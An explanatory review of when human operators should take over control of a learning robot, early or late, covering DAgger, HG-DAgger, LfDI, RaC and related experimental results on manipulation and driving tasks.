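# Early versus late human takeover in robot learning

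## How robots learn from human takeovers

Many robots now learn manual work, such as folding clothes or plugging in connectors, by imitating people. A person performs the task many times by remote control, and engineers train a program, called a policy, to turn camera images and joint readings into the commands the person gave. The largest policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, pretrained networks that also take a written instruction. A new policy typically fails on some attempts, so the engineers run it on the robot while an operator watches. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator takes control and corrects it, and the engineers add the recording of that correction to the training data. The takeover is the moment when control passes to the operator.

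An operator can take over at the first sign of trouble or wait until the robot is about to fail beyond recovery. The timing affects what the robot's training recordings contain, how often something breaks, and how much work the operator does.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The recordings pair each state s (what the sensors measure about the scene and the robot's joints) with the action a that the expert took there. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over all recorded pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, like fitting a curve to points.

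Supervised learning assumes that the examples met in use resemble those met in training. A robot violates this assumption because its own actions determine which state comes next. A small error puts the gripper a few millimetres from anywhere the expert ever held it. The policy has no data there, so its next action is a little worse and the gripper drifts further, a process called compounding error. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a policy that errs with probability ε per step on states the expert visits can make up to H²ε more mistakes than the expert over H steps, compared with Hε if errors did not compound. For a 600-step task and an error rate of one in a thousand, Hε is 0.6 mistakes per attempt, while H²ε is 360, more than half the steps. This is a worst case, though some problems do show quadratic growth.

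Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple steering controller for a racing game on laps driven by a human expert. The kart could fall off the track, and training on more expert laps did not reduce the falls. The laps were nearly all alike, so they gave the controller little information about how to get back from the edge.

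Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with task length, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. The proof does not cover policies that output a short sequence of actions at once, a practice known as action chunking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, then proved that chunking prevents this exponential growth in systems that are stable without feedback, and that adding noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations prevents it in systems without that stability. Compounding error is therefore a weaker argument for human takeovers than it was in 2010,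 since chunking is now common and neither remedy requires an expert to watch the learner.

Corrections still seem to provide a benefit that chunking does not. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that outputs 50 actions at a time on several hundred human demonstrations of folding a box and hanging a jacket. On average, the policy got 6.82% of the way through the tasks. After two rounds of corrections, each with 60 successful corrected attempts per task, it got 79.77% of the way. However, part of that gain is unrelated to drift, because the original demonstrations recorded motion but not force, and both tasks depend on force.

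### From DAgger to human takeovers

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner runs its current policy, and the expert labels every state it visits with the right action. DAgger adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the full dataset, and repeats the cycle. In the racing game, with one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds.

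DAgger's guarantee replaces H²ε with roughly uHε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total loss grows in proportion to task length. If the mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the advantage over cloning disappears. The guarantee thus depends on whether errors can still be undone, which also determines how long an operator can wait before taking over.

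DAgger has serious drawbacks when a person provides the labels. A 30-second task at 20 control steps per second contains 600 states. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that someone would have to label all 600 for every attempt, each time estimating a precise arm movement without making it. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested DAgger-style labeling in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, with ten people and a physical robot that had to push one object clear of a cluster. The labels were often inconsistent, and after 60 trajectories, policies trained on them succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 60% for policies trained on plain demonstrations. Another drawback is that a half-trained policy controls the physical robot while the person labels.

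DAgger has an option that lets the expert act part of the time, decided by a weighted coin toss at every step. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argued in *HG-DAgger* that this suits people badly, because someone whose steering takes effect only intermittently perceives a lag and starts to overcorrect. In their human-gated version, from the late 2010s, the policy runs until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then has sole control until choosing to hand it back, and only the human-controlled steps enter the training data. In a trial with a real car driving among simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the policy trained by behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues considered this too little data for statistical conclusions. They also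 warned that the method does not fit settings where the human cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

HG-DAgger, or something close to it, is now a standard way to correct robot arms. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu et al., 2025) compared it with plain cloning on a two-armed robot. With 20 trajectories each on an industrial part-transport task, cloning reached 58.3% success and training with takeovers reached 91.7%, and the trajectories with takeovers contained significantly fewer human-controlled steps. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu et al., 2026) applied the same scheme to a 6.6-billion-parameter VLA model that folds laundry.

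Keeping only the human-controlled segments is a convention, but Mandlekar and colleagues argued that without the robot's own steps in the data, the retrained policy can change its behaviour substantially and fail in new places. Liu and colleagues tested this on their box and jacket tasks. Training on the human-controlled segments alone gave 69.77% average progress after two rounds, ten points less than training on the complete corrected attempts. The complete attempts also contain more data, which may explain part of the difference.

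### What the takeover time decides

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, a paper about robots that request help themselves, give a formula that serves equally well when a person decides. Let o_t be the robot's observation at step t, π the learned policy, π* the expert and T the takeover time. The action at each step is then

- a_t ~ π(o_t) for t < T
- a_t ~ π*(o_t) for t ≥ T

and the training data gain only the pairs (o_t, a_t) from T onwards. In their version the expert finishes the attempt; in HG-DAgger the expert's part ends when the human hands control back.

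T determines how long the robot runs under a policy that may be failing, and so how much risk the attempt carries. It also determines the state in which the demonstration begins. Waiting longer therefore normally both increases the risk and changes what the operator demonstrates. The exception is rewinding, where the robot moves back to an earlier state before the correction starts. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes such a setup, in which the operator selects a point from the last five seconds.

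In an invented example, a robot has to pick up a peg, carry it to a block, line it up with a hole, push it in and let go. The attempt lasts 30 seconds at 20 steps per second, or 600 steps. The policy picks up and carries the peg reliably but is weak at alignment, which runs from step 240 to step 360. On this attempt, the peg visibly starts to tilt in the gripper at step 240. If nobody intervenes, it falls at step 360 and rolls off the table.

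Suppose a competent operator needs 120 steps to align the peg from a good starting position, plus 10 steps to straighten it first if it is slightly tilted, or 60 if it is half out of the gripper. In both cases the operator returns control once the peg is aligned.

| | Takeover at step 250 | Takeover at step 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the tilt became visible | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Time left before the drop | 5.5 s | 1 s |
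| Faulty robot steps, not used for cloning | 10 | 100 |
| Recovery segment (straightening the peg) | 10 steps | 60 steps |
| Corrective segment (aligning it) | 120 steps | 120 steps |
| Human steps kept for training | 130 | 180 |
| Control returns to the policy | step 380 | step 520 |

Both recordings contain a full alignment, but the corrections before it differ. The takeover at step 250 shows how to fix a slight tilt and has no example of a nearly lost peg. The takeover at step 340 shows how to save a nearly lost peg. It doesn't show what to do at step 250, because the policy was still in control then and the cloned data excludes the policy's actions.

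The mix also depends on how one counts. Suppose the engineers set a limit of 2,340 human-controlled steps, known as an expert-action budget. They could record 18 takeovers at step 250, with 2,160 steps of alignment and 180 of recovery, or 13 takeovers at step 340, with 1,560 steps of alignment and 780 of recovery. If the operator must instead finish every attempt, each recording gains 240 steps of pushing and releasing that the policy could already do. Alignment then makes up 32% of the early recordings and 29% of the late ones, a much smaller difference than before. A comparison of takeover times is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the operator let go.

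### The two instructions

In an early takeover, the operator takes control as soon as the robot deviates from what the task needs, or before a deviation they expect, without waiting to see whether the robot corrects itself. In the example, the takeover happens at step 240 plus the operator's reaction time.

In a late takeover, the operator takes control when failure is close but still preventable. The operator is instructed to let the robot continue while a rescue remains likely, and to take over just before it becomes unlikely. The last recoverable moment is the latest point from which a specified kind of help still usually leads to success. It must fall some way before step 360, because a person needs time to react and then secure the peg. The size of that gap should be measured rather than assumed.

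Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, represent the instructions to take over early or late with a single threshold, α. Their operator adds up the robot's errors over a recent window of steps and takes over when the sum exceeds α. Raising α delays takeovers, although a single critical error can trigger one whether α is low or high. The human supervisors in their simulated driving sessions followed a threshold less consistently. They sometimes failed to react in time, sometimes waited to see whether the vehicle would recover, and sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash.

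The instructions that laboratories report are looser than either definition. Su and colleagues' operators stepped in when the robot's state was unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal, criteria that cover both early and late moments. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and intervened when they judged the behaviour unsuccessful or progress insufficient. They tended to act when the robot stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case, so they were not the flawless π* of the formula.

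Four quantities matter in choosing between the instructions:

- damage and resets, meaning broken or dropped objects and the occasions when someone has to restore the scene
- operator time, which includes watching as well as steering
- the amount of human-controlled data needed to reach a given level of performance
- final unassisted success, the share of attempts that the retrained policy completes with nobody helping

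The late takeover in the peg example takes 50 more steps of steering than the early one, but an operator who waits will also see some deviations correct themselves and will not have to steer in those cases. Which instruction uses less operator time overall depends on how often that happens. The instruction can also affect the intervention rate, a popular measure of progress. Su and colleagues treat this rate as a practical sign of whether a policy still needs correcting, which is reasonable while the instruction stays the same. If operators are told to wait longer, the rate can fall without any improvement in the policy.

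Much of the published evidence comes from experiments without a human operator. For their simulated tests, Wu and colleagues replaced the operator with a trained policy that contributed whenever the action it would have taken differed from the learner's by more than a set margin. Because this rule responds to deviation rather than approaching failure, it resembles early takeover by an operator whose attention never lapses.

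## The case for taking over at the first deviation

The most obvious reason to take over early is to stop a faulty policy from breaking things. Kelly and colleagues let the expert judge which states are unsafe, and a cautious expert takes over well before a collision. The danger of waiting is obvious with a car, but at a workbench it depends on the equipment and the objects. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes hardware failures with dexterous robot hands as prohibitively costly, and its operators step in before a failure happens. *MILE* (2025) notes that people are more likely to intervene when the possible outcome is worse, for instance when the robot holds a glass jar rather than a plastic one.

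Taking over early also leaves room for lapses of attention. In the peg example, an operator who plans to take over at step 340 has one second to spare, so looking away for two seconds means losing the peg. An operator who plans to take over at step 250 can look away for the same two seconds and still have 3.5 seconds left.

### Learning to avoid the error

Advocates of early takeover argue that it teaches the robot more than late takeover does, in addition to being safer. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. An operator who takes control just before the impact demonstrates how to avoid hitting a tree. The recording doesn't cover the point where the robot left its path, so the robot may well veer off again and need another rescue. These rescues continue until an operator takes over early enough to show the robot how to stay on course.

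When the human takes over late, as in the peg example, the cloned data contain no correct action for the steps between the mistake and the takeover. The retrained policy will probably repeat its old mistake unless the later correction happens to generalise to those earlier steps. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small decision problem in which a policy can copy every human correction perfectly and still need correcting on every attempt.

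The same objection applies to a takeover at the first visible sign of trouble, which also comes after the mistake, but the delay is shorter. Ten steps after the peg starts to tilt, the scene still looks much as it did when the tilt began, so a network that learns the correction there will probably also apply it a little sooner. After 100 steps the scene looks very different, so the correction is less likely to carry over to the earlier steps. Only an operator who acts before the mistake can eliminate the delay. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, helped their operators do this by displaying the robot's predicted path.

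A related argument applies to methods that learn only from the fact that a person intervened, and not from what the person did next. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a learner that tries to avoid being stopped by a supervisor who can only press an emergency stop. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. But a great many policies, including useless ones, avoid being stopped if the supervisor reacts only to one disastrous action in one state. In a simulated moon landing where the supervisor stopped the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground, one learner avoided the stops by staying away from the ground.

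A delay makes a stop signal harder to learn from because the stop no longer directly follows the action that warranted it. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with a computed expert whose stops came a fixed number of steps late. A learner that relied on stops alone succeeded 62% of the time with no delay, between 27% and 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and at most 2% with delays of 32 or 64 steps. A second learner, which also stayed close to a policy cloned from demonstrations, succeeded at least 99% of the time at every delay. So late stops did great harm only when the learner had no other information about the task. Most robots that people correct by takeover start from demonstrations, so they have such information.

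### A model of the late operator

Zhu and colleagues give the most direct test of the avoidance argument. In the full form of their threshold model, the expert privately assigns a cost c*(s, a) to each action a that the robot takes in state s, and takes over at step t when

- c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α

where w is the number of past steps the expert keeps in mind and α is the threshold.

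In an invented example, w is 30 and a car steers slightly wrong at a cost of 1 per step. An expert with a threshold of 5 takes over on the sixth step, and one with a threshold of 20 takes over on the 21st. An expert with a threshold of 40 never reacts to the drift, because the window holds 31 steps and the sum cannot exceed 31. A violent swerve with a cost of 50 makes all three experts take over at once. Zhu and colleagues describe a distracted supervisor as an expert with a high threshold.

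People cannot report their own α as a number, so the human experts in the driving experiments rated each takeover on a four-level scale:

1. The vehicle has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or a small deviation.
2. The vehicle has made a significant mistake. It will crash within 10 steps without help, has slowed down substantially, or has missed a clear chance to complete the task.
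3. The situation is critical, and the run will end unless the expert acts immediately.
4. The vehicle has already crashed, or the expert has taken control too late to save the run.

Zhu and colleagues started the experts at a low target level and raised it after a fixed number of takeovers, to imitate a supervisor who comes to trust an improving policy. The target was only guidance, and after each takeover the experts reported the level at which they had actually intervened.

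### Extracting the lesson from a late takeover

If late takeovers teach a robot too little about avoiding trouble, the operator can take over sooner, or the training method can work out afterwards which of the robot's own actions led to it. Zhu and colleagues propose a training method for the second approach, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). It extends the method of Spencer and colleagues, which marks the last few steps before a takeover as bad. If an operator takes over late, the steps worth examining reach much further back and include many harmless ones. When Zhu and colleagues marked all of the last 30 steps as bad, the resulting policy performed poorly.

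LfDI instead compares stretches of driving in pairs. Suppose the expert took over at level 3 in one stretch and let another pass while working at level 1. The first stretch must contain more error, because it exceeded a high threshold while the second stayed below a low one. The reverse case allows no conclusion, because a stretch that a lenient expert let pass may contain more error than one that a strict expert interrupted.

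From many such pairs, LfDI trains a network c(s, a) that estimates the cost of any action in any state. For stretches i and j with estimated total costs C_i and C_j, the predicted probability that i is the worse one is

- P(i worse than j) = exp(C_i) / (exp(C_i) + exp(C_j))

so totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the known orderings. The comparisons alone constrain the costs too weakly, and on the highway task a version that used nothing else ended 99% of its runs in a crash or a similar failure. LfDI therefore also adds random noise to the expert's recorded actions and trains the network to output the size of that noise as the cost.

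The last step retrains the policy π from scratch to minimise

- c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

plus a penalty on large network weights. The second term is ordinary cloning of the expert's action a* and applies only where the expert had control. The first applies everywhere, including the pre-takeover segment, meaning the robot's own actions just before the human took over. HG-DAgger has no counterpart to it.

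### Early and late takeovers on equal data

Only one experiment by Zhu and colleagues compares takeover times directly. It uses Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped body that has to walk. People find the body too hard to control, so a trained policy acted as the expert, deciding when to take over and supplying the corrections. Zhu and colleagues measured an action's error as its squared difference from the action the expert would have chosen. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in average takeover delay.

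| Delay of the takeovers | Reward | Terminations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

The ± figures are one standard deviation, and Zhu and colleagues give no unit for terminations. Compared with high delay, low delay raised the reward by 25% and cut terminations by about two thirds. Neighbouring rows overlap somewhat, so the difference between low and high delay is the best-supported part of the result. Since the datasets were the same size, the late-takeover data did worse because of its content.

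LfDI recovered part of this loss without earlier takeovers. On high-delay data with only 150 takeovers, it earned a reward of 3863, against 3344 for HG-DAgger. This closed about 60% of the gap between HG-DAgger's high-delay and low-delay results. Zhu and colleagues also report that with more takeovers, every method easily approaches the expert's performance on Humanoid. On that task, delay may mainly increase the number of corrections the robot needs, with little effect on how well it can eventually perform.

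The computed expert also makes early takeover look better than it would with a person, because it can measure a small error in the joint commands at the step where it occurs. The people in *Q-OIL* mostly took over once progress had stalled, well after a single bad action. The low-delay row is therefore closer to an upper limit on what an early instruction could achieve than to a forecast for human operators.

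### The driving results

The three driving tasks did use human experts, who controlled acceleration and steering in a two-dimensional traffic simulator. Highway rewards distance covered in 500 steps on a busy four-lane road. Roundabout requires the car to enter and leave by the correct exit, and Intersection requires a left turn across traffic. A run ends if the car collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

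| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance, simulator units | 510 | 928 |
| Highway | Runs terminated | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Task completed | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Runs terminated | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | Task completed | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection | Runs terminated | 45% | 40% |

These figures compare training methods on takeovers with a mixture of delays, not early takeovers with late ones, so they support the avoidance argument only indirectly. If copying corrections taught the policy to avoid errors, also penalising the steps before each takeover should help little. It helped a great deal on Highway but much less on Intersection, where other simulated cars sometimes crash and block the road, which limits completion for every method.

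On Highway, LfDI also learned from unsupervised runs, in which every termination automatically counted as level 4. Without those runs, its termination rate rose to 50%, still far below HG-DAgger's. It also rose, to 58%, when Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' ratings with the target levels that the experts had only loosely followed. LfDI also had more takeovers to learn from on Highway than on any other task, with over 2,200.

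Another comparison tested whether people could supply the same information more directly, by judging pairs of driving segments. Human experts judged at least as many pairs as there had been takeovers, but a policy trained with their judgements still terminated in 83% of Highway runs. Spencer and colleagues' method terminated in every Highway run. It treats any behaviour the operator doesn't correct as acceptable, and an operator who takes over late leaves many errors uncorrected.

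### From crashes to missed grasps

In Humanoid and in all three driving tasks, a serious error ends the attempt. The humanoid earns no more reward after it falls, and the car cannot retry the junction after it crashes. In these tasks u, the term in DAgger's guarantee for the lasting effect of a single mistake, is large, so avoiding the error matters far more than knowing how to respond to it.

Many manipulation errors are less serious. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which trains robot arms with both automated and human interventions, describes a ring-transfer task in which the gripper closes without grasping anything. The automated assistance reopens the gripper and tries again, and the transfer succeeds without a person. A policy that will sometimes miss must be able to recover this way, but it would get no examples to learn from if a person took over before every miss. The retry depends on detecting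 the miss. With a competing system, the robot continued the transport motion with an empty gripper, and the attempt would have failed without a human takeover.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite of the Humanoid result in a simulated manipulation task, opening a drawer. With equal expert-action budgets, immediate takeovers led to 42% success and takeovers at step 80 led to 78%. This shows that earlier takeover is not always better, but it does not refute the case for reacting to the first deviation, because the immediate takeovers happened at a fixed moment whether or not the robot had made a mistake.

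The Humanoid result applies best to the parts of manipulation that a robot cannot retry, such as the moment before a peg rolls off the table or a glass jar slips. The advantage of early takeover should be smaller for a grasp that the robot can attempt again, but Zhu and colleagues did not estimate its size.

### Errors the robot would have repaired

An operator who always takes over at the first sign of trouble never finds out which deviations would have corrected themselves. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a participant supervising a mobile robot waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Taking over sooner would have used the operator's time on a problem the robot could sometimes solve alone.

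In the peg example, an early takeover takes 130 steps of steering and a late one takes 180. If a share p of the tilts corrects itself before step 340, an operator who waits steers for an average of 180 × (1 − p) steps per tilt. Waiting therefore requires less steering than taking over early only if p exceeds about 28%. This rough calculation ignores dropped pegs, which make waiting worse, and the attention both operators give to watching.

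An unnecessary takeover can also spoil an attempt that was going well. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI supervisor watched a robot policy and intervened when it judged something was wrong. With supervision, the robot solved 37 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone, but it failed 11 that the policy had solved alone. The supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three of these, its corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second try. It also told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn, which may have been a false alarm. Some of the 11 failures may be due to chance, since a policy that succeeds once can fail the next time without interference, and the closed gripper was a fault in the tool. Still, handing over control carries its own risk, and an operator who takes over at every deviation takes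 that risk more often.

Some advocates of acting before the error accept part of this objection. Cai and colleagues note that pre-emptive takeovers leave the training data with too few of the risky states the robot will enter when it runs alone, and their method adds training signals to compensate. Spencer and colleagues, using a computed expert in a driving simulator, found that an expert that was very eager to intervene and one that was very reluctant both taught less efficiently than one in between. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that, for robots that also learn from reward, exploring within safe limits often works better than frequent guidance in some highly uncertain states.

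*DexPIE* (2026) describes a way to correct early while still observing the error. The robot runs on its own until it fails. Operators then restore the scene to the same stage and take over before the point of failure, producing a failed and a corrected version of that stage. By then they know that the robot would not have repaired the error in that run. Each correction requires one real failure and one reset, which is acceptable for a missed grasp but not with the fragile hands and glass jars that make early takeover attractive.

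## The case for waiting until failure is near

Even a well-trained robot will sometimes make errors, because objects slip and cloth folds in unexpected ways. Advocates of late takeover conclude that the robot needs examples of recovering from these errors, and that an operator who steps in at the first deviation records few of them. They also argue that an operator who waits can see which deviations the robot corrects on its own, and only has to steer when it cannot.

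### Recovery as a separate skill

Ordinary demonstrations contain little recovery, because the people who record them try to do the task cleanly. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used dataset of robot demonstrations, and found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes.

A policy trained on clean data can do very well from normal starts but badly from other states. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation. They collected runs in which something had gone wrong, replayed the actions until the deviation had become lasting, and let a policy continue from there. On LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of trials from normal starts but only 48% from the deviations. The VLA model π0.5 succeeded slightly less often from normal starts (94.17%) but more often from the deviations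 (64.4%), so high success from normal starts is a poor guide to how well a policy recovers.

On a second benchmark, RoboTwin, four policies faced deviations from their own failed runs and recovered in only 15% to 20% of trials. For each policy, the best of the other three recovered from the same deviations in 58% to 70% of trials. Part of this gap is due to selection, because Li and colleagues discarded any deviation that the original policy later repaired in the same run. But the other policies' results show that many of these situations were still recoverable, so a demonstration from there could teach the failing policy something it lacks.

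Li and colleagues also found that examples of recovery help. They trained a second controller on other policies' successful recoveries and let it act for 30 steps before π0.5 resumed. Recovery on LIBERO rose from 64.4% to 71.2%. The examples probably need to come from the stage where the robot fails, because a policy can recover well at one stage and poorly at another. One policy recovered from a badly positioned gripper 86% of the time while approaching an object, but only 22% while placing one.

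Hu and colleagues argue that recovery is also easier to learn than the task itself. To hang a shirt, a robot has to insert the hanger into the collar precisely, but it can back off to many positions before trying again. A robot that can back off reliably can keep retrying, and the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds 60% of the time and the robot backs off successfully after 90% of failures. With up to three attempts, it completes the stage 89% of the time. Retries then raise the chance of completing five such stages from 8% to 57%. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail, but a policy that misjudges the collar's position may well miss it the same way every time.

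### Errors that need no rescue

People who know a robot well tend to wait longer before helping it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched the same recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once in each. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who knew the robot better and so gave it more time to solve problems itself. Only five participants counted as experienced. The study also does not show that waiting produces better training data, because nobody trained the robot on the interventions.

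*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a robot would have recovered without help. In the simulated tasks, a monitor raised an alarm if the robot stalled after most successful runs would have finished, and an automated planner then attempted a rescue. Sheng and colleagues reran the task several times from the moment of each alarm, with and without the rescue. They kept 87 of the 175 rescues as necessary. In the other 88 cases the policy recovered by itself, so about half of the rescues were unnecessary even though the alarm came late. An operator at a real robot cannot replay the scene to check whether help is needed, so waiting will reduce needless rescues but not eliminate them.

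Including the needless rescues in the training data did little harm. A corrective controller trained on all 175 rescues performed about as well as one trained on only the 87 necessary ones. The controller was a small network that read only joint angles, so a full policy might react differently. If the result holds more widely, unnecessary takeovers mainly waste the operator's time.

Waiting is much less useful in runs heading for failure. In *RESCUE* (2026), only 14 of 66 failed simulated runs had a state from which the policy could recover by continuing. That sample excludes runs in which the robot corrected its error and succeeded, so it understates how often robots correct themselves in general.

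*Recova* (2026) describes a system that gives the robot the first chance to recover. A monitor checks the scene every ten seconds and distinguishes a stalled task from a scene that needs correction. If the robot has already learned a suitable recovery skill, it gets one attempt of up to 50 seconds. The operator takes control only if the attempt fails or the robot has no such skill, so the operator has less to do as the robot learns more skills.

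### RaC's two rules

Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed RaC, a training method built around recovery and correction. They first train a policy on full demonstrations, then alternate between human takeovers and retraining, as in HG-DAgger. Operators hold virtual-reality controllers and press a side button to take control of the robot's arms. They take over when failure looks imminent and then follow two rules.

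The first rule is to recover and then correct, so the operator returns the robot to a familiar state and carries out the current stage of the task from there. If the operator takes over at step t, the first part of the intervention counts as a recovery segment when it ends in a state typical of the demonstrations before step t. The second part counts as a corrective segment when it ends in a state typical of the demonstrations after step t.

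When the hanger catches on the collar, for example, a RaC operator pulls it back and inserts it again, whereas an operator working in the usual HG-DAgger style would try to finish the insertion from where the hanger got stuck. Pulling back undoes progress, so this recovery segment looks like poor performance. Hu and colleagues include it on purpose because it shows the robot how to return to a state where its existing training is useful.

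Operators cannot easily tell which states are familiar to the policy, so Hu and colleagues give them a visual guide. Software tracks the grippers through the overhead video of the original demonstrations and turns their positions into a heatmap laid over the operator's live camera picture. For example, when a robot packing a burger into a takeaway box fails to scoop it up with the spatula, the operator moves the gripper back to the area marked for that stage and tries again. The heatmap shows only where the grippers were in the demonstrations, so it does not show whether the burger itself has moved to an unfamiliar place.

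The second rule is to end the episode as soon as the intervention is over. Suppose the operator in the peg example aligns the peg and hands control back. The policy then starts pushing from a position it might rarely reach alone. If it fails and the operator corrects it again, the second correction covers a situation the policy may seldom meet in use. Hu and colleagues would rather use the data budget to improve alignment first. Once the policy can align the peg itself, later rounds will show how it pushes from the positions it reaches on its own.

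If the episode ends after each takeover, someone has to reset the scene every time, and data on the later stages accumulate slowly while the robot is still failing at the early ones. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, a guide for the robot-learning library LeRobot, adopts RaC's recover-then-correct sequence but lets the policy continue after each correction, so an operator can take over several times in one episode.

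RaC leaves the training objective unchanged. The policy learns by behavior cloning on the original demonstrations, the human-controlled segments and any run the robot completed without help.

### RaC's results

Hu and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot with three tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger. They ran 60 trials of each policy on each task, and 100 trials of each policy on a simulated assembly task.

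With five hours of training data, the RaC policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials. An uncut recording on the project page for *RaC* contains 48 successes in 60 trials, or 80%. Hu and colleagues compare their result with those of two larger projects:

| System | Shirt-hanging data | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |
| ALOHA Unleashed | about 89 hours | 75% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours | about 64% |

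The claim that RaC needs about a tenth of the data is based on these figures, but the three projects used different robots, and GR-3's also had to turn its base towards the clothes rack. The 89 hours is an estimate that assumes one minute for each of 5,345 demonstrations. Hu and colleagues estimated GR-3's success rate by measuring the bars in a published diagram.

Comparisons on the same robot are more informative. On shirt hanging, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as training on full demonstrations alone. Hu and colleagues made this comparison on only one of the real tasks, because collecting enough full demonstrations for the others would have cost too much. RaC also consistently outperformed HG-DAgger-style collection, a reasonably strong baseline that did better than full demonstrations on the same amount of human data.

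In Hu and colleagues' simulated assembly task, the ratio of recovery to correction frames in each intervention stayed between about 1:1 and 1:2 with RaC. Without RaC's first rule, it ranged from 1:3 to 1:10, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. Operators therefore record little recovery unless told to.

Hu and colleagues tested the second rule, ending the episode after an intervention, by adding it to HG-DAgger-style collection. Performance improved faster with additional data than when the policy continued after the intervention. Neither version used the first rule, so the experiment shows that ending the episode helps with conventional corrections, but it doesn't measure how much the second rule contributes to RaC.

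Hu and colleagues also counted the recoveries in successful runs by policies from different training rounds. The average number rose roughly in line with the success rate. They compare this to language models solving more problems when they reason for longer. The pattern fits the idea that retries cause success, but it is only a correlation. Later policies had more training data of every kind and may have improved for other reasons. The count also excludes failed runs, in which the robot may have retried repeatedly. A stronger test would take a single policy, limit how often it can retry and measure how far its success rate falls.

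Experiments without human operators offer some independent support for backing off. Li and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 74% of trials when it started 30 steps before the deviation point, compared with 64.4% when it started at that point. Sheng and colleagues programmed a stalled robot, without any learning, to return to the pose it had held 120 steps earlier. This raised success by about 15 percentage points on a task with a hammer and a block, while pausing the arm changed it by less than two points. On three other tasks, returning to the earlier pose produced no detectable gain, and on one of them it may have spoiled runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Backing off seems to help with only some kinds of failure.

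### How much of the gain is due to timing

None of Hu and colleagues' experiments compares early takeovers with late ones, so the results don't show that waiting contributed to RaC's measured gain. The paper is also unclear about when operators should take over. In the abstract, they intervene when failure appears imminent, but in the introduction they take control as soon as the robot starts to deviate. Hugging Face's guide likewise lists both imminent failure and deviation from the expected path as signs for operators to watch for.

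Timing could still contribute indirectly, because an operator who takes over very early has little to recover from. In the peg example, the ratio of recovery to correction is 1:12 for the takeover at step 250 and 1:2 for the takeover at step 340. The second ratio is within RaC's range, so waiting alone could produce a similar mix, though the example is invented. But an operator can also get more recovery data without waiting longer by following RaC's first rule, as long as the robot has already left familiar states.

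The first rule may even make timing less important. If the operator always returns the robot to the same area before correcting, the correction starts from roughly the same place whether the takeover was early or late. The takeover time would then mainly affect the recovery segment and the risk of damage. This does not hold if the robot has already moved or dropped something, because returning the gripper does not restore the objects.

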